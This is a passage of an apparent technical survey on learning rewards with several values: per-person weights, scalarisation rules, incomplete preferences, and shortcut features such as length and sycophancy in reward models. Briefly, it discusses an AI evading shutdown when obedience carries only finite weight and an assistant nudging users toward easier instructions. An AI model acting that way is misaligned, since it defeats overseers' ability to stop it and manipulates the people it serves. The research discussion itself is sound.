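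These results are weak evidence about real people, because the simulated people all shared a single grounding and combined their values in a weighted sum. They also answered far more questions than real people would. In the firefighters' world, 11 of the 15 judged 300 pairs each time, every 500 steps for 200,000 steps. That averages about 88,000 pairs for each of the 15, with three answers per pair. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list reducing the number of questions among the requirements for practical use.

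Weights are also hard to learn when the options that serve one value usually serve another too. In related work on individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ran into this problem in a simulation of route choice based on Shanghai's roads. If the fastest road is nearly always the safest too, drivers with opposite weights make the same choices, and their records don't show which value each driver puts first.

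### Unnamed coordinates

Separate questions about every value are expensive, and somebody has to list the values first. The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues needs only ordinary comparisons and an anonymous tag showing which comparisons came from the same person. The score that person h gives to response y to prompt x is

r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y) · w_h

where φ(x, y) is a vector of features that everyone shares and w_h is the person's own list of weights. Suppose one response has features (2, 0.5) and another has (1, 2). A person with weights (1, 0.2) scores them at 2.1 and 1.4, and a person with weights (0.2, 1) scores them at 0.9 and 2.2.

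Engineers replace the single output of an ordinary reward model with several outputs, one for each feature. Training adjusts the features and all the raters' weights together. To add a new person, engineers keep the features fixed and fit only that person's weights. This last step is logistic regression, a standard problem in which an algorithm can't get stuck on a second-best answer.

Park and colleagues had already analysed a similar design, along with a version that learns one reward model per cluster of people for cases where each person has given too few answers. Their guarantees require raters diverse enough that their weights cover every direction in the feature space. If no rater cares about noise, for example, the model can't learn a noise feature from their comparisons. It then can't score options suitably for a later customer who hates noise, however many questions that customer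 answers.

Barreto and colleagues prove a related result about how to spend a budget of labels. For a given model, they bound the difference between its error on the training labels and its error on the whole population. If m raters give n labels each, the bound depends mainly on

√((V₁/n + V₂) / m)

where V₁ is the variance of the error within one rater's answers and V₂ is the variance between raters. Extra labels from the same raters reduce only the first part. If both variances are 0.05, then with 95% confidence the full bound is 0.35 for ten raters who give 100 labels each, and 0.03 for a thousand raters who give one label each. A single label says very little about that rater's own weights, though, so the best number of raters in practice is probably lower than the bound suggests.

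The main experiments used simulated users and 60,829 comparisons of chatbot responses. Barreto and colleagues defined 13 features of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and each user either liked or disliked each one. The model was not given these features and had to learn its own. After ten answers from each of 500 new users, it predicted about 70% of their other preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, language models since replaced by newer ones, did no better than chance when given the same ten answers in a prompt.

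Another comparison shows why the tags matter. Barreto and colleagues fitted personal weights to the last layer of an ordinary reward model that had been trained on everyone's labels together. This did no better than the single score. Training a network to predict only the average label does little to preserve the features on which people disagree.

The simulated users suited the model because their preferences were weighted sums of features. For a harder test, Barreto and colleagues used eight or ten existing reward models as stand-ins for users, and kept only the comparisons on which more than two of them disagreed with the majority. The reward-feature model matched or beat the single score in most cases. But each stand-in was trained on many people's labels, so its preferences were probably less distinctive than a real person's.

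### Uncertainty about a person's weights

Someone who has answered three questions can get the same fitted weights as someone who has answered three hundred, but the weights based on three answers are much less reliable. In PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations with language models, each person had only 5.7 conversations on average. Lee and colleagues therefore represent each person by a probability distribution, which is wide if the answers are few or inconsistent.

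Their network turns each answer into an estimated position and a variance, and gives more influence to answers with a lower variance. For example, positions of 1 and 3 with variances of 1 and 4 combine into a position of 1.4 with a variance of 0.8. The model then compares the person's distribution with a small set of shared reference distributions, each linked to one feature, and gives more weight to the features whose references are closest. The model can therefore apply patterns from other people's answers to a new person.

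The method also makes predictions more cautious when a person's weights are spread over features that disagree. Suppose one feature favours the first response by 3, another favours the second by 1, and the person weights them equally. The average gap is 1, which would normally give a 73% chance that the person chooses the first response. The adjusted formula gives 65%.

In the most diverse version of a test with simulated users, this method predicted 95.1% of new users' choices. A single shared score predicted 90.5%, and two earlier methods with personal weights predicted 88.6% and 81.1%. Personal weights fitted to a few answers can therefore be less accurate than a shared score. On PRISM, accuracy for new people improved much less, from 60.2% to 61.6%. The predicted probabilities improved more than the accuracy, and their average error on PRISM fell by 68%.

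A model can also adapt to someone without fitting weights, by taking their earlier choices as input. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a simplified version of the transformer, the network behind most language models, cannot do this correctly for every new person, even with unlimited choices. This simplified version averages the choices and multiplies the result by fixed numbers. With a single feature and preferences of strength 1, 2 and 4, the averages would be 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96. If the multiplier is right for the weakest preference, the model estimates the others at 1.65 and 2.09 instead of 2 and 4.

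Sun and colleagues conclude that yes-or-no comparisons are not enough, and they add response time as a sign of how strong the preference is. However, their proof covers only their simplified model. Logistic regression would recover all three strengths from the same choices if people's mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

### What the coordinates mean

Completely different features can produce the same scores, so the comparisons don't support Barreto and colleagues' suggestion to read each learned feature as a criterion that people use. The trip that scores 6 for speed and 2 for safety gets 4.8 from a dispatcher with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Replacing the two features with their sum, 8, and their difference, 4, and changing the weights to 0.5 and 0.2 also gives 4.8, and the scores would match for every other trip.

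This works for any matrix M that has an inverse. Multiplying the features by M and the weights by the transposed inverse of M leaves every score unchanged:

(Mφ) · (M⁻ᵀw) = φ · w

The mixture is harmless if engineers use the features only to predict choices, but it matters if someone labels a feature "safety" and turns up its weight. Designers often require weights to be positive and add up to 1, which rules out many mixtures but not all. For example, if everyone's weights lie between 0.2 and 0.8, new features made from 80% of one old feature and 20% of the other fit equally well. A person whose weights were 0.8 and 0.2 then seems to care about only one thing.

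Separate comparisons for each value prevent this mixing, but they don't determine the scale of each coordinate. Doubling every safety score doesn't change which trips are safer, but it can change which trip wins overall, because equal weights then count safety twice as much as speed. For example, if two trips score (6, 2) and (3, 4) on speed and safety, equal weights of one half give them 4 and 3.5, so the first wins. With the safety scores doubled, they get 5 and 5.5, so the second wins.

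Bradley-Terry training settles on a scale that reflects how consistently people choose, so a value that is easier to judge gets a larger scale even if it matters less. The scale also depends on the design of the network. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues limited each coordinate to between −1 and 1 per step for the firefighters, and to between −100 and 100 for the car.

An algorithm that learns the weights together with the coordinates can compensate for differences in scale. If safety is at double scale, a dispatcher who cares equally about both values gets weights of 2/3 for speed and 1/3 for safety. The model still predicts their choices correctly, but the weights don't show how much they care about each value. We can still compare two people within the same model, since the one with the higher safety weight will give up more speed for safety. Differences in scale become dangerous when a manager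 sets the weights by hand or copies them from a model with other scales.

### What comparisons can still guarantee

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies how much an algorithm can learn about several values from overall comparisons alone. A person can call the first trip better, the second trip better, the two equal, or the two incomparable. Drago and colleagues treat incomparable pairs as evidence that the values conflict, whereas Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that people declined to compare.

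Their extension of the Bradley-Terry formula makes a trip more likely to win when its advantages across all the values add up to more. The answer "incomparable" becomes more likely when those advantages differ more from one value to another. With typical settings and two values, a trip that scores 3 higher on both values has a probability of about 0.88 of winning. If it scores 3 higher on one value and 3 lower on the other, the probability of "incomparable" is about 0.70.

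The main theorem assumes that answers follow this formula, that the designers know how many values there are, and that the comparisons are varied enough. The answers then determine the sum of the coordinates exactly, but not the scale of the differences between coordinates, so scores of (6, 2) and (5, 3) can fit equally well if the person's sensitivity to conflict is adjusted to match. With two values, the only other ambiguity is which coordinate represents which value.

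With three or more values, infinitely many sets of coordinates fit the same answers. Suppose one model rates a trip 3 better than another on speed and equal on safety and noise, or (3, 0, 0). A second model rates it 1 worse on speed and 2 better on both safety and noise, or (−1, 2, 2). These differences have the same sum and the same spread, so if the second model transforms every other trip in the same way, it predicts the same answers.

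Some guarantees still hold. A policy that is best for the unweighted sum of the learned coordinates is also best for the unweighted sum of the true ones. With two values, every policy that is best for some weighting of the learned coordinates is also best for some weighting of the true ones, as long as the designers don't set the sensitivity to conflict too low. However, the agent may miss policies that strongly favour one value.

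With three values, the result depends on how far the weights are from equal. For weights such as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, no other policy can improve on one value without doing worse on another. For weights such as 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, another policy might be better on all three values, but not by more than about 12% of the largest range that any value covers. Even when all the weight is on one value, this limit is at most 25%. With more than three values, the theorem covers only weights close to equal, and the region it covers shrinks as the number of values grows.

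These guarantees rule out wasteful policies, but they don't ensure that the agent makes the trade-off someone asked for. In the example with speed, safety and noise, suppose a manager gives the learned speed coordinate a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. The resulting policy is the best one for true weights of about 0.07 on speed and 0.47 on each of the others. Asking people to compare the trips on speed alone would expose the error, because they would say the first trip was faster, while the model would score it as slower.

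## Settling trade-offs between value coordinates

In the delivery example, the scores for speed and safety were (10, 0) for Route A, (0, 10) for Route B and (4, 4) for Route C. To choose a route, the agent still needs a scalarisation, which is a rule that turns several scores into one number or ranking.

The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest weighted sum. Suppose option A scores 10 on speed and 0 on safety, B scores 0 on speed and 10 on safety, and C scores 4 on both. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, A totals 10w, B totals 10(1 − w), and C always totals 4. At least one of A and B totals 5 or more for any w, so the rule never selects C, even though neither A nor B beats it on both values.

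An option is on the Pareto front if no other option is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. All three routes are on the front. On a graph of speed against safety, C lies below the straight line from A to B, in a dent called a non-convex part of the front. An option in such a dent never has the highest weighted sum, so adjusting the weights can't make the van take Route C. If C scored 6 on both values instead of 4, it would lie above the line and have the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

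### Four rules

A weighted sum with positive weights never picks an option that another option beats on every value. It also makes the exchange rate between values explicit. With weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on safety, a point of safety is worth two thirds of a point of speed. But a weighted sum does not guarantee a minimum score on any value. At those weights A scores 6 and C scores 4, so the van takes A, which is fast but has a safety score of 0. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, object to weighted sums in language models because a high enough score for helpfulness can hide a serious breach of safety.

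A threshold guarantees a minimum. The company could ask for the fastest route with a safety score of at least 3, which is C, or at least 5, which is B. The rule ignores differences in safety among routes that meet the minimum, and among routes that miss it. With a minimum of 3, a score of 9 counts for no more than a 3, and a route at 2.9 loses to a route at 3 however much faster it is. In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) point out that a slight error in a learned score can move an option across the threshold and change the outcome completely. With a single reward, the same error could only swap two options that were almost equally good.

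Lexicographic priority ranks options by the most important value and uses the next value only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. If safety comes first, the van takes B. No gain in speed can make up for even a tiny loss of safety, so a route scoring 10 for safety and 0 for speed beats one scoring 9.99 and 10. Learned scores rarely tie exactly, so in practice speed might never affect the choice. Engineers often add a threshold and treat all routes above the minimum safety score as tied on safety.

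Strict priority makes more sense for a few instructions that nothing should outweigh. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes it for shutdown instructions. If obeying had only a finite weight, a valuable enough task could justify evading shutdown.

Maximin picks the option whose worst score is highest. The worst scores of A, B and C are 0, 0 and 4, so it picks C. This protects the value with the lowest score but ignores improvements in the others, so a route scoring 4 and 10 would only tie with C. Maximin also assumes that a 4 for speed and a 4 for safety mean the same thing, which is hard to justify for learned coordinates whose scales are partly arbitrary. Halving every safety score would make safety the lowest score more often, and the agent would then give it more priority.

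### Each trip or the average over trips

If the van alternates between A and B, it averages 5 for speed and 5 for safety over many trips, which beats C on both. Maximin can now lead to two different choices, depending on when the agent applies it.

Let G be the vector of total scores for a trip, and u the rule that turns it into a single score. The company can score the average trip, u(E[G]), or average the scores of the trips, E[u(G)]. Suppose u takes the worst coordinate. Alternating gives an average trip of (5, 5), which scores 5 and beats C's 4 under the first method. But each separate trip has a worst coordinate of 0, so alternating scores 0 under the second method and C wins. With a weighted sum, both methods give the same result, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

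Whether to judge results by their average or one at a time depends on the people they affect. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) compares two commuters. One has a monthly travel budget and needs to be on time at least 75% of the time, so averages suit them. The other can't be late on any day, so each trip has to count separately. For the van, fuel costs can be averaged over a month, but a safe trip on Tuesday doesn't make up for a cyclist's injury on Monday.

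An agent can also apply the rule to every step. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car, where many gentle bumps don't add up to the injury from one violent crash, so a sensible rule scores each impact before adding the scores. They argue that several timescales can matter in the same problem. In their example, three employees share three tasks involving a toxic substance, and an employee's daily dose is the task's toxicity × (1 − the employee's skill), plus some noise. The most skilled employee (0.75) gets about 17.5 a day from the most toxic task (70), which is under the daily limit of 25. But doing that task every day for a 30-day month adds up to about 525, which is over the monthly limit of 400.

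A policy trained on daily doses kept the employees on the tasks that matched their skills. A policy trained on each month's total rotated them between tasks, so everyone ended near 400 but sometimes exceeded the daily limit. Policies trained on the long-run average, or on all three timescales together, protected the two more skilled employees and mostly gave the worst task to the third.

Timing probably doesn't explain all of these differences. The monthly rule gives each employee a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 at the limit, and adds the three scores. Keeping everyone near 400 therefore scores about 1.5, while sacrificing the third employee scores about 1.9. The noise is too small for the order of averaging to change that, so the policy that rotated everyone was not the best one under its own rule. Mertens and colleagues used a different training algorithm for each timescale, which may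 account for part of the result. The sacrifice also has a simpler cause, which is that the sum of people's scores can be higher when one person is sacrificed, even if each person's score includes a threshold.

### Why step-by-step addition breaks down

Q-learning estimates an action's value by adding the next reward to the best estimate for the state that follows. This method is based on the Bellman equation, which applies only when the best way to finish a trip doesn't depend on the rewards already collected.

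Suppose the van reaches a bridge, where the fast finish scores (4, 0) for speed and safety and the safe finish scores (0, 4). With equal weights, either finish adds 2 to the weighted score, whatever happened before the bridge. Under maximin, the better finish depends on the first half of the trip. If that half scored (4, 0), the safe finish brings the total to (4, 4), which scores 4, and the fast finish brings it to (8, 0), which scores 0. If it scored (0, 4), the fast finish is better. The van is at the same bridge in both cases, so no single action value for the fast finish can be right for both.

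Engineers can repair this by adding the running totals to the state, but the agent then has many more states to learn about. The repair works if the rule applies to each trip, but can fail if it applies to the average over trips. Ding and colleagues study the second case in a small game in which a spaceship flies to a planet and back. The agent should minimise travel time while completing at least 88% of missions. An indirect flight never fails, and takes 12 units of time going out and 10 coming back. A direct flight succeeds 90% of the time, and averages 5.5 units going out and 7.9 coming back. The best plan is to fly out directly and return indirectly, which completes 90% of missions and averages 14.5 units per mission, including failed ones.

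An agent choosing its return route at the far planet sees that a direct return is faster and has a 90% chance of success, which meets the threshold. If it always returns directly, flying out directly as well would lower the success rate to 81%, so it has to fly out indirectly and needs 19.9 units on average for the same 90% success rate. Keeping running totals doesn't help, because the agent would need to account for missions that failed on the way out, and it reaches the far planet only on missions that didn't.

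Policy-gradient methods avoid the Bellman equation by adjusting the whole policy in the direction that raises the final score. But the adjustment depends on the slope of the rule at the policy's true average, which the algorithm can only estimate from samples. Suppose the rule is a logarithm, whose slope at x is 1/x. If the true average is 2 but half of the sample estimates are 1 and half are 3, the estimated slopes average 0.67 instead of 0.5.

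Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show that because of this bias, existing methods need roughly 16 times as much data to halve the permitted error, compared with 4 times in ordinary reinforcement learning. Their algorithm brings the factor back to 4 by mixing many small samples with a few large ones. A simpler algorithm also achieves a factor of 4 for sufficiently smooth rules. However, their proofs don't cover hard thresholds or plain maximin, whose slope jumps when a different coordinate becomes the worst. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that several non-linear rules consistently worsened the results of PPO, a popular algorithm that limits the size of each policy change. So weighted sums are common partly because they are easy to train.

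### What a single reward can express

A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action, like the van's −1 for each minute. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when one such reward can replace several. They describe a task as a ranking of all possible policies, based on each policy's expected total for every value. Their theorem says that if any single Markovian reward produces this ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards also produces it:

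R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + …

So if no weighted sum gives the right ranking, no single Markovian reward does. This rules out the other three rules, except in cases where the values never really conflict:

- *Lexicographic priority* has an equivalent single reward if no two of the values rank policies in truly different ways. Values that rank all policies equally, identically or in exactly opposite orders don't count as different.
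- *Maximin* has one if the same value has the lowest total under every policy, so that only this value ever matters.
- *A minimum for one value, then as much as possible of another* has one if every policy reaches the minimum, if no policy exceeds it, or if both values rank policies identically.
- *Counting how many thresholds a policy meets* has one if, for each threshold, either all policies meet it or none do.

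The theorem is about ranking every policy, but sometimes designers only need one particular policy to come out best. If that policy always takes the same action in the same state, some reward will make it the best. For example, a reward of 1 for every correct turn on Route C makes C the best route. But the designers then have to know in advance which policy they want. Skalse and Abate also argue that training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too. This seems right for large neural networks.

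The theorem also assumes that the states are fixed and that rewards add up step by step. A reward model that scores a whole trip at once can avoid the theorem's limits, because a network can learn to give a low score to any trip with a near miss, however fast the trip was.

### The dispute over scalar reward

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximise a single numerical reward. On conflicting goals, they write that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They treat methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases, and expect a solution to the general problem to cover those cases too.

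Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry. They argue that weighted sums miss the non-convex parts of the Pareto front, and that no single number can represent lexicographic priority. They also argue that an agent with separate rewards can adapt quickly when priorities change. If the delivery company gives more weight to safety, an agent that has learned about speed and safety separately can switch to a safer policy almost at once, while an agent trained only on their sum has no record of which trips were safe.

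Vamplew and colleagues also use biology to argue that a single signal could not combine drives such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Evolution selects only for reproduction, but the animals it produces have these separate drives. The example shows that separate drives are useful, but it also fits Silver and colleagues' view fairly well, because a process with one objective produced those drives.

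Supporters of a single reward can also add running totals to the state. Mertens and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Cai and colleagues, who do this and then construct a single reward with the same best policy as a non-linear rule applied to each trip. A weighted sum can also reproduce lexicographic priority when scores come in fixed steps. If scores run from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01, a weight of 1,001 on safety and 1 on speed puts safety first as long as outcomes are certain. When outcomes depend on chance, average safety can differ by less than 0.01, and a large gain in speed can then outweigh it.

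The best argument for weighted sums comes from a theorem about groups of people that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences follow a utility function, and that the group's do too. It also assumes that whenever two lotteries give every person the same expected utility, they give the group the same expected utility. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. Skalse and Abate describe their own theorem as a generalisation of Harsanyi's.

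We can apply Harsanyi's condition to speed and safety instead of people. Suppose Route D scores 5 on both. Tossing a coin between A and B also gives an average of 5 on both, so the condition requires the company to be indifferent between D and the coin toss. Maximin applied to each trip violates this condition because D's lowest score is 5, while the coin toss always leads to a trip whose lowest score is 0. Maximin applied to averages treats D and the coin toss as equal, but it ranks the coin toss above both A and B, which it ranks equally. This violates the independence condition required for a utility function.

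Anyone who rejects weighted sums must therefore reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions. Rejecting indifference between D and the coin toss seems reasonable when the company has promised a minimum level of safety on every trip, but is harder to justify when only the monthly totals matter. Silver and colleagues' claim about what a single reward could produce in principle is plausible, but keeping the scores separate is better engineering when priorities may change or some minimum must hold.

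### When neither option is better

Harsanyi's argument, like each of the four rules, assumes that the company can compare every pair of options, but people sometimes can't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. Philosophers call values incommensurable if no common scale measures them, and call the resulting preferences incomplete.

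Slightly improving one of two options shows whether someone is indifferent between them or has a gap in their preferences. If the two options were exactly equal, adding ten dollars to one would make it better. But someone deciding whether to emigrate would probably remain just as undecided if offered ten dollars to go, which suggests a gap.

A common way to represent incomplete preferences is a set of utility functions, where the agent prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives it a higher score. Suppose a company weighs speed against one other value, with weights that sum to 1, and accepts any weight on speed from 0.3 to 0.7. Option A scores 10 on speed and 0 on the other value, and option B scores the reverse. With a weight of 0.3 on speed, A totals 3 and B totals 7. At 0.7 the totals are reversed, so the agent prefers neither. Raising A's speed score to 11 doesn't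 change this, because at 0.3 A still totals only 3.3 against B's 7.

An odd consequence of this representation is that an agent can prefer a gamble to an option without preferring either possible result of the gamble to that option. In the original three routes, a coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 5 at every weight, and C scores 4 at every weight, so the agent prefers the coin toss to C. But it doesn't prefer A to C, because A scores only 3 when speed has weight 0.3, and it doesn't prefer B to C, because B scores only 3 when speed has weight 0.7. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes a principle, Negative Dominance, that forbids this, and proves that it conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. The paper favours giving up independence. Designers who keep sets of utility functions have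 to accept preferences like this one.

An agent that faces a gap can choose arbitrarily, stick to a default or leave the choice to a person. Rădulescu and colleagues describe systems that compute a set of policies containing a best one for every plausible utility function, then let the user choose from the set. This suits a patient who can't say exactly how to weigh a cure against its side effects but can compare a few treatments. Bao and colleagues recommend that language models ask for missing information or refer contested cases to someone accountable. A self-driving van with half a second to brake doesn't have time to ask, so it needs a default.

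A traditional objection is that agents with incomplete preferences are easy to exploit. Suppose the van has the improved Route A, with a speed score of 11. Someone offers to swap it for B, and then to swap B for the original A. The agent has no preference against either swap, but if it accepts both, it ends up with a worse version of what it had. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite replies by Thornley and Petersen, who point out that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses by remembering which options it has turned down and never accepting one that is worse than any of them.

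Gaps in an agent's preferences can even be useful. An assistant that maximizes its total reward for carrying out instructions has an incentive to persuade its user to give easier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant complete preferences about how to carry out any given sequence of instructions, but no preference between different sequences. It would then carry out each instruction well without having a reason to influence which one comes next. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

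### Weights that change with circumstances

People's priorities also change with the situation. The company might want more weight on safety when the road is icy and more on speed when a parcel contains medicine. A programmer can write these rules, or a network can learn to set the weights from the current state.

*Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested the learned version in a simulated three-by-three grid with a fruit tree and a box of batteries. Picking fruit counts as achievement, and batteries restore the agent's energy, which falls with every action. Liu and colleagues first trained one network to act well under any weighting of achievement and energy, and then froze it. They trained a second network to choose the weights at each step, with a reward of 1 for every step the agent survived and no other reward.

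| Who or what sets the weights | Average steps survived | Average fruit collected |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed weights (0.5 each) | 12.88 | 1.75 |
| Handwritten rule based on energy | 11.81 | 1.47 |
| Handwritten rule based on batteries left | 14.53 | 1.24 |
| Learned network | 14.97 | 1.37 |
| No weights, trained directly to survive | 16.00 | 0.09 |

The learned weights were sensible. Of the states in which the weight-setting network put almost all the weight on achievement, 93.3% had no batteries left to collect. But it beat the better handwritten rule by less than half a step, so a programmer who understood the game could have achieved most of its advantage over fixed weights by hand. It also did not survive as long as the agent trained directly to survive, because it could only choose among behaviours that the frozen network already had.

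Changing the weights doesn't remove the limits of a weighted sum. If the van chooses among three complete routes, it still never takes C, because each choice uses one set of weights. It can alternate between A and B, which is better on average than C, but each trip then scores 0 on one value.

The larger risk is that the weights will shift in states unlike those in training. Liu and colleagues' network ends with a softmax, a formula that turns any numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. If the raw outputs for speed and safety are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If an unfamiliar road sign pushes the first output to 9, the weight on safety falls to 0.0003. The weights are still positive and still add up to 1, so engineers can't tell from their format that the van is now almost ignoring safety.

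Training may not protect a value even in familiar states. The second network received no reward for achievement or energy, and learned to weigh them only as far as this helped the agent survive. If a delivery company trained such a network on punctuality alone, and accidents were too rare in training to make many parcels late, the network might give safety almost no weight. The company could set a lower limit for the safety weight, or enforce a minimum safety score outside the network. A lower limit of 0.3 would prevent the collapse to 0.0003, but the agent would still depend on a safety score that another network must compute for the same unfamiliar road.

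## How learned scores behave on unfamiliar inputs

Engineers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out from training. These come from the same people, tasks and period as the training comparisons, so they contain the same coincidences. Suppose that in every pair of van trips, the safer trip took place in daylight and the other at night. A network that scores daylight instead of safety will rank all the held-out pairs correctly, but it will have no basis for ranking two trips that both take place at night.

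### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but isn't what people care about. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) created one for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. In the training data, the larger cube was always red. An ordinary reward model that received the state of the scene as numbers ranked 98% of held-out pairs correctly. When the researchers swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 54%, little better than guessing. The accuracy of a model that received camera images fell from 83% to 17%, so it usually preferred the smaller cube, which was now red.

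Bradley-Terry training can produce this result even though size predicts the labels just as well as colour. Suppose the score is a × size + b × colour, both weights start at zero, and the preferred cube always leads by 1 on size and by 2 on colour, because colour is easier to read from an image. Each weight grows in proportion to its feature's lead, so b grows twice as fast as a. When a is 0.5 and b is 1, the gap between the cubes' scores is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, and the model predicts the label with 92% probability. If the colours are swapped, the gap is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and the model gives the wrong cube an 82% chance of being preferred. Training on more pairs of the same kind would raise that percentage.

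In text, the known shortcuts include length, tone and sycophancy, which means flattering the user or agreeing with them. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, found that an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length and to some extent with the other two. Length is particularly unreliable because the preferred response tends to be longer in some datasets and shorter in others. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, report that the preferred response was longer in 56–59% of pairs in three helpfulness datasets, but in only 34–43% in three harmlessness datasets. The harmlessness figures may be lower because refusals are short. A network that learned from the helpfulness datasets to favour long responses would do worse than chance on the harmlessness datasets.

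### From one dataset to another

Le and colleagues also measured how well reward models transfer between datasets about the same value. They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Researchers use this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The team trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on half of a dataset with the original labels, then used it to label the other half for training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly after training on HelpSteer3, one of the helpfulness datasets.

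| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Strong model, weak labels | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Strong model, original labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Strong model, weak labels, anchored | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |

The fall from 75.7% to 54.4% overstates the effect of the shift, because Anthropic Helpful is a harder dataset. Even a strong model trained on its own labels gets only 72.6% there. Models trained on HelpSteer3 score 18 points lower than that with weak labels and 12 points lower with the original labels. Across the 24 transfers Le and colleagues tested, the average loss was 6.4 points, with 5.2 due to the change of dataset and 1.2 due to the weak labels. Better labels from the same source would therefore have removed only a small part of the loss.

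Some of these losses may reflect different standards among the people and models that labeled the datasets, rather than mistakes by the network. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the UltraFeedback labels come from GPT-4's ratings. The experiment cannot separate the effect of different standards from that of a network learning the wrong features.

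The last row of the table shows a fix that Le and colleagues call anchoring. A language model already represents many features that help in judging text, and training on one narrow dataset can overwrite some of them. Anchoring adds a penalty for moving the network's activations away from those of the original language model. It cut the average loss to 5.5 points and lengthened training by about 14%, but in one transfer with Qwen models, the anchored strong model scored 56.8%, below its weak teacher's 59.4%.

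### Values inherited from the language model

Anchoring also preserves any leanings the language model had before it was trained on comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such leanings in 10 leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used prompts that asked for a one-word answer and scored every token in the vocabulary as a response. This shows exactly which tokens a reward model ranks highest and lowest, which would be impossible for longer responses because there are too many to score.

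An earlier study by some of the same researchers tried the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" on two reward models from one developer, trained on the same comparisons. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest. To test this more widely, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of such prompts, half of them about the worst thing ever. They compared the ranks of 263 words that psychologists had classified as agency (individual achievement, as in "success" and "skills") or communion (relationships, as in "love" and "friends").

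Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the models ranked words for "the worst thing ever". The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is a moderate difference, and the two families still had much in common. On average, the Llama-based models' ten highest-ranked tokens included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma-based models' included 5 communion words and no agency words.

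The same split appears in the probabilities that the original language models give to these words. Christian and colleagues also calculated the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, using the log ratio of their probabilities. Tokens that neither model would ever use can have enormous ratios, so they weighted each ratio by the token's average probability:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

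where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. A word that goes from 0.1 to 0.4 scores 0.35. A junk token that goes from one in a billion to one in a million has a much larger log ratio but scores only 0.000003. Out of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that the researchers tried, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

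Training on comparisons reduces the bias, but slowly. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring them close. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did, still differed from both after 100,000. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000, but that team had used a penalty that preserves the original model's abilities, much as anchoring does.

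One-word answers are a narrow test, and a preference for "Freedom" may have little effect on how a model answers a question about tax. But one simple explanation for the result is that few comparisons in a preference dataset are about the greatest thing ever, so the labels barely affect those scores and the starting network largely determines them. The starting network should also largely determine scores on any other subject that the labels don't cover.

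### Same meaning, different score

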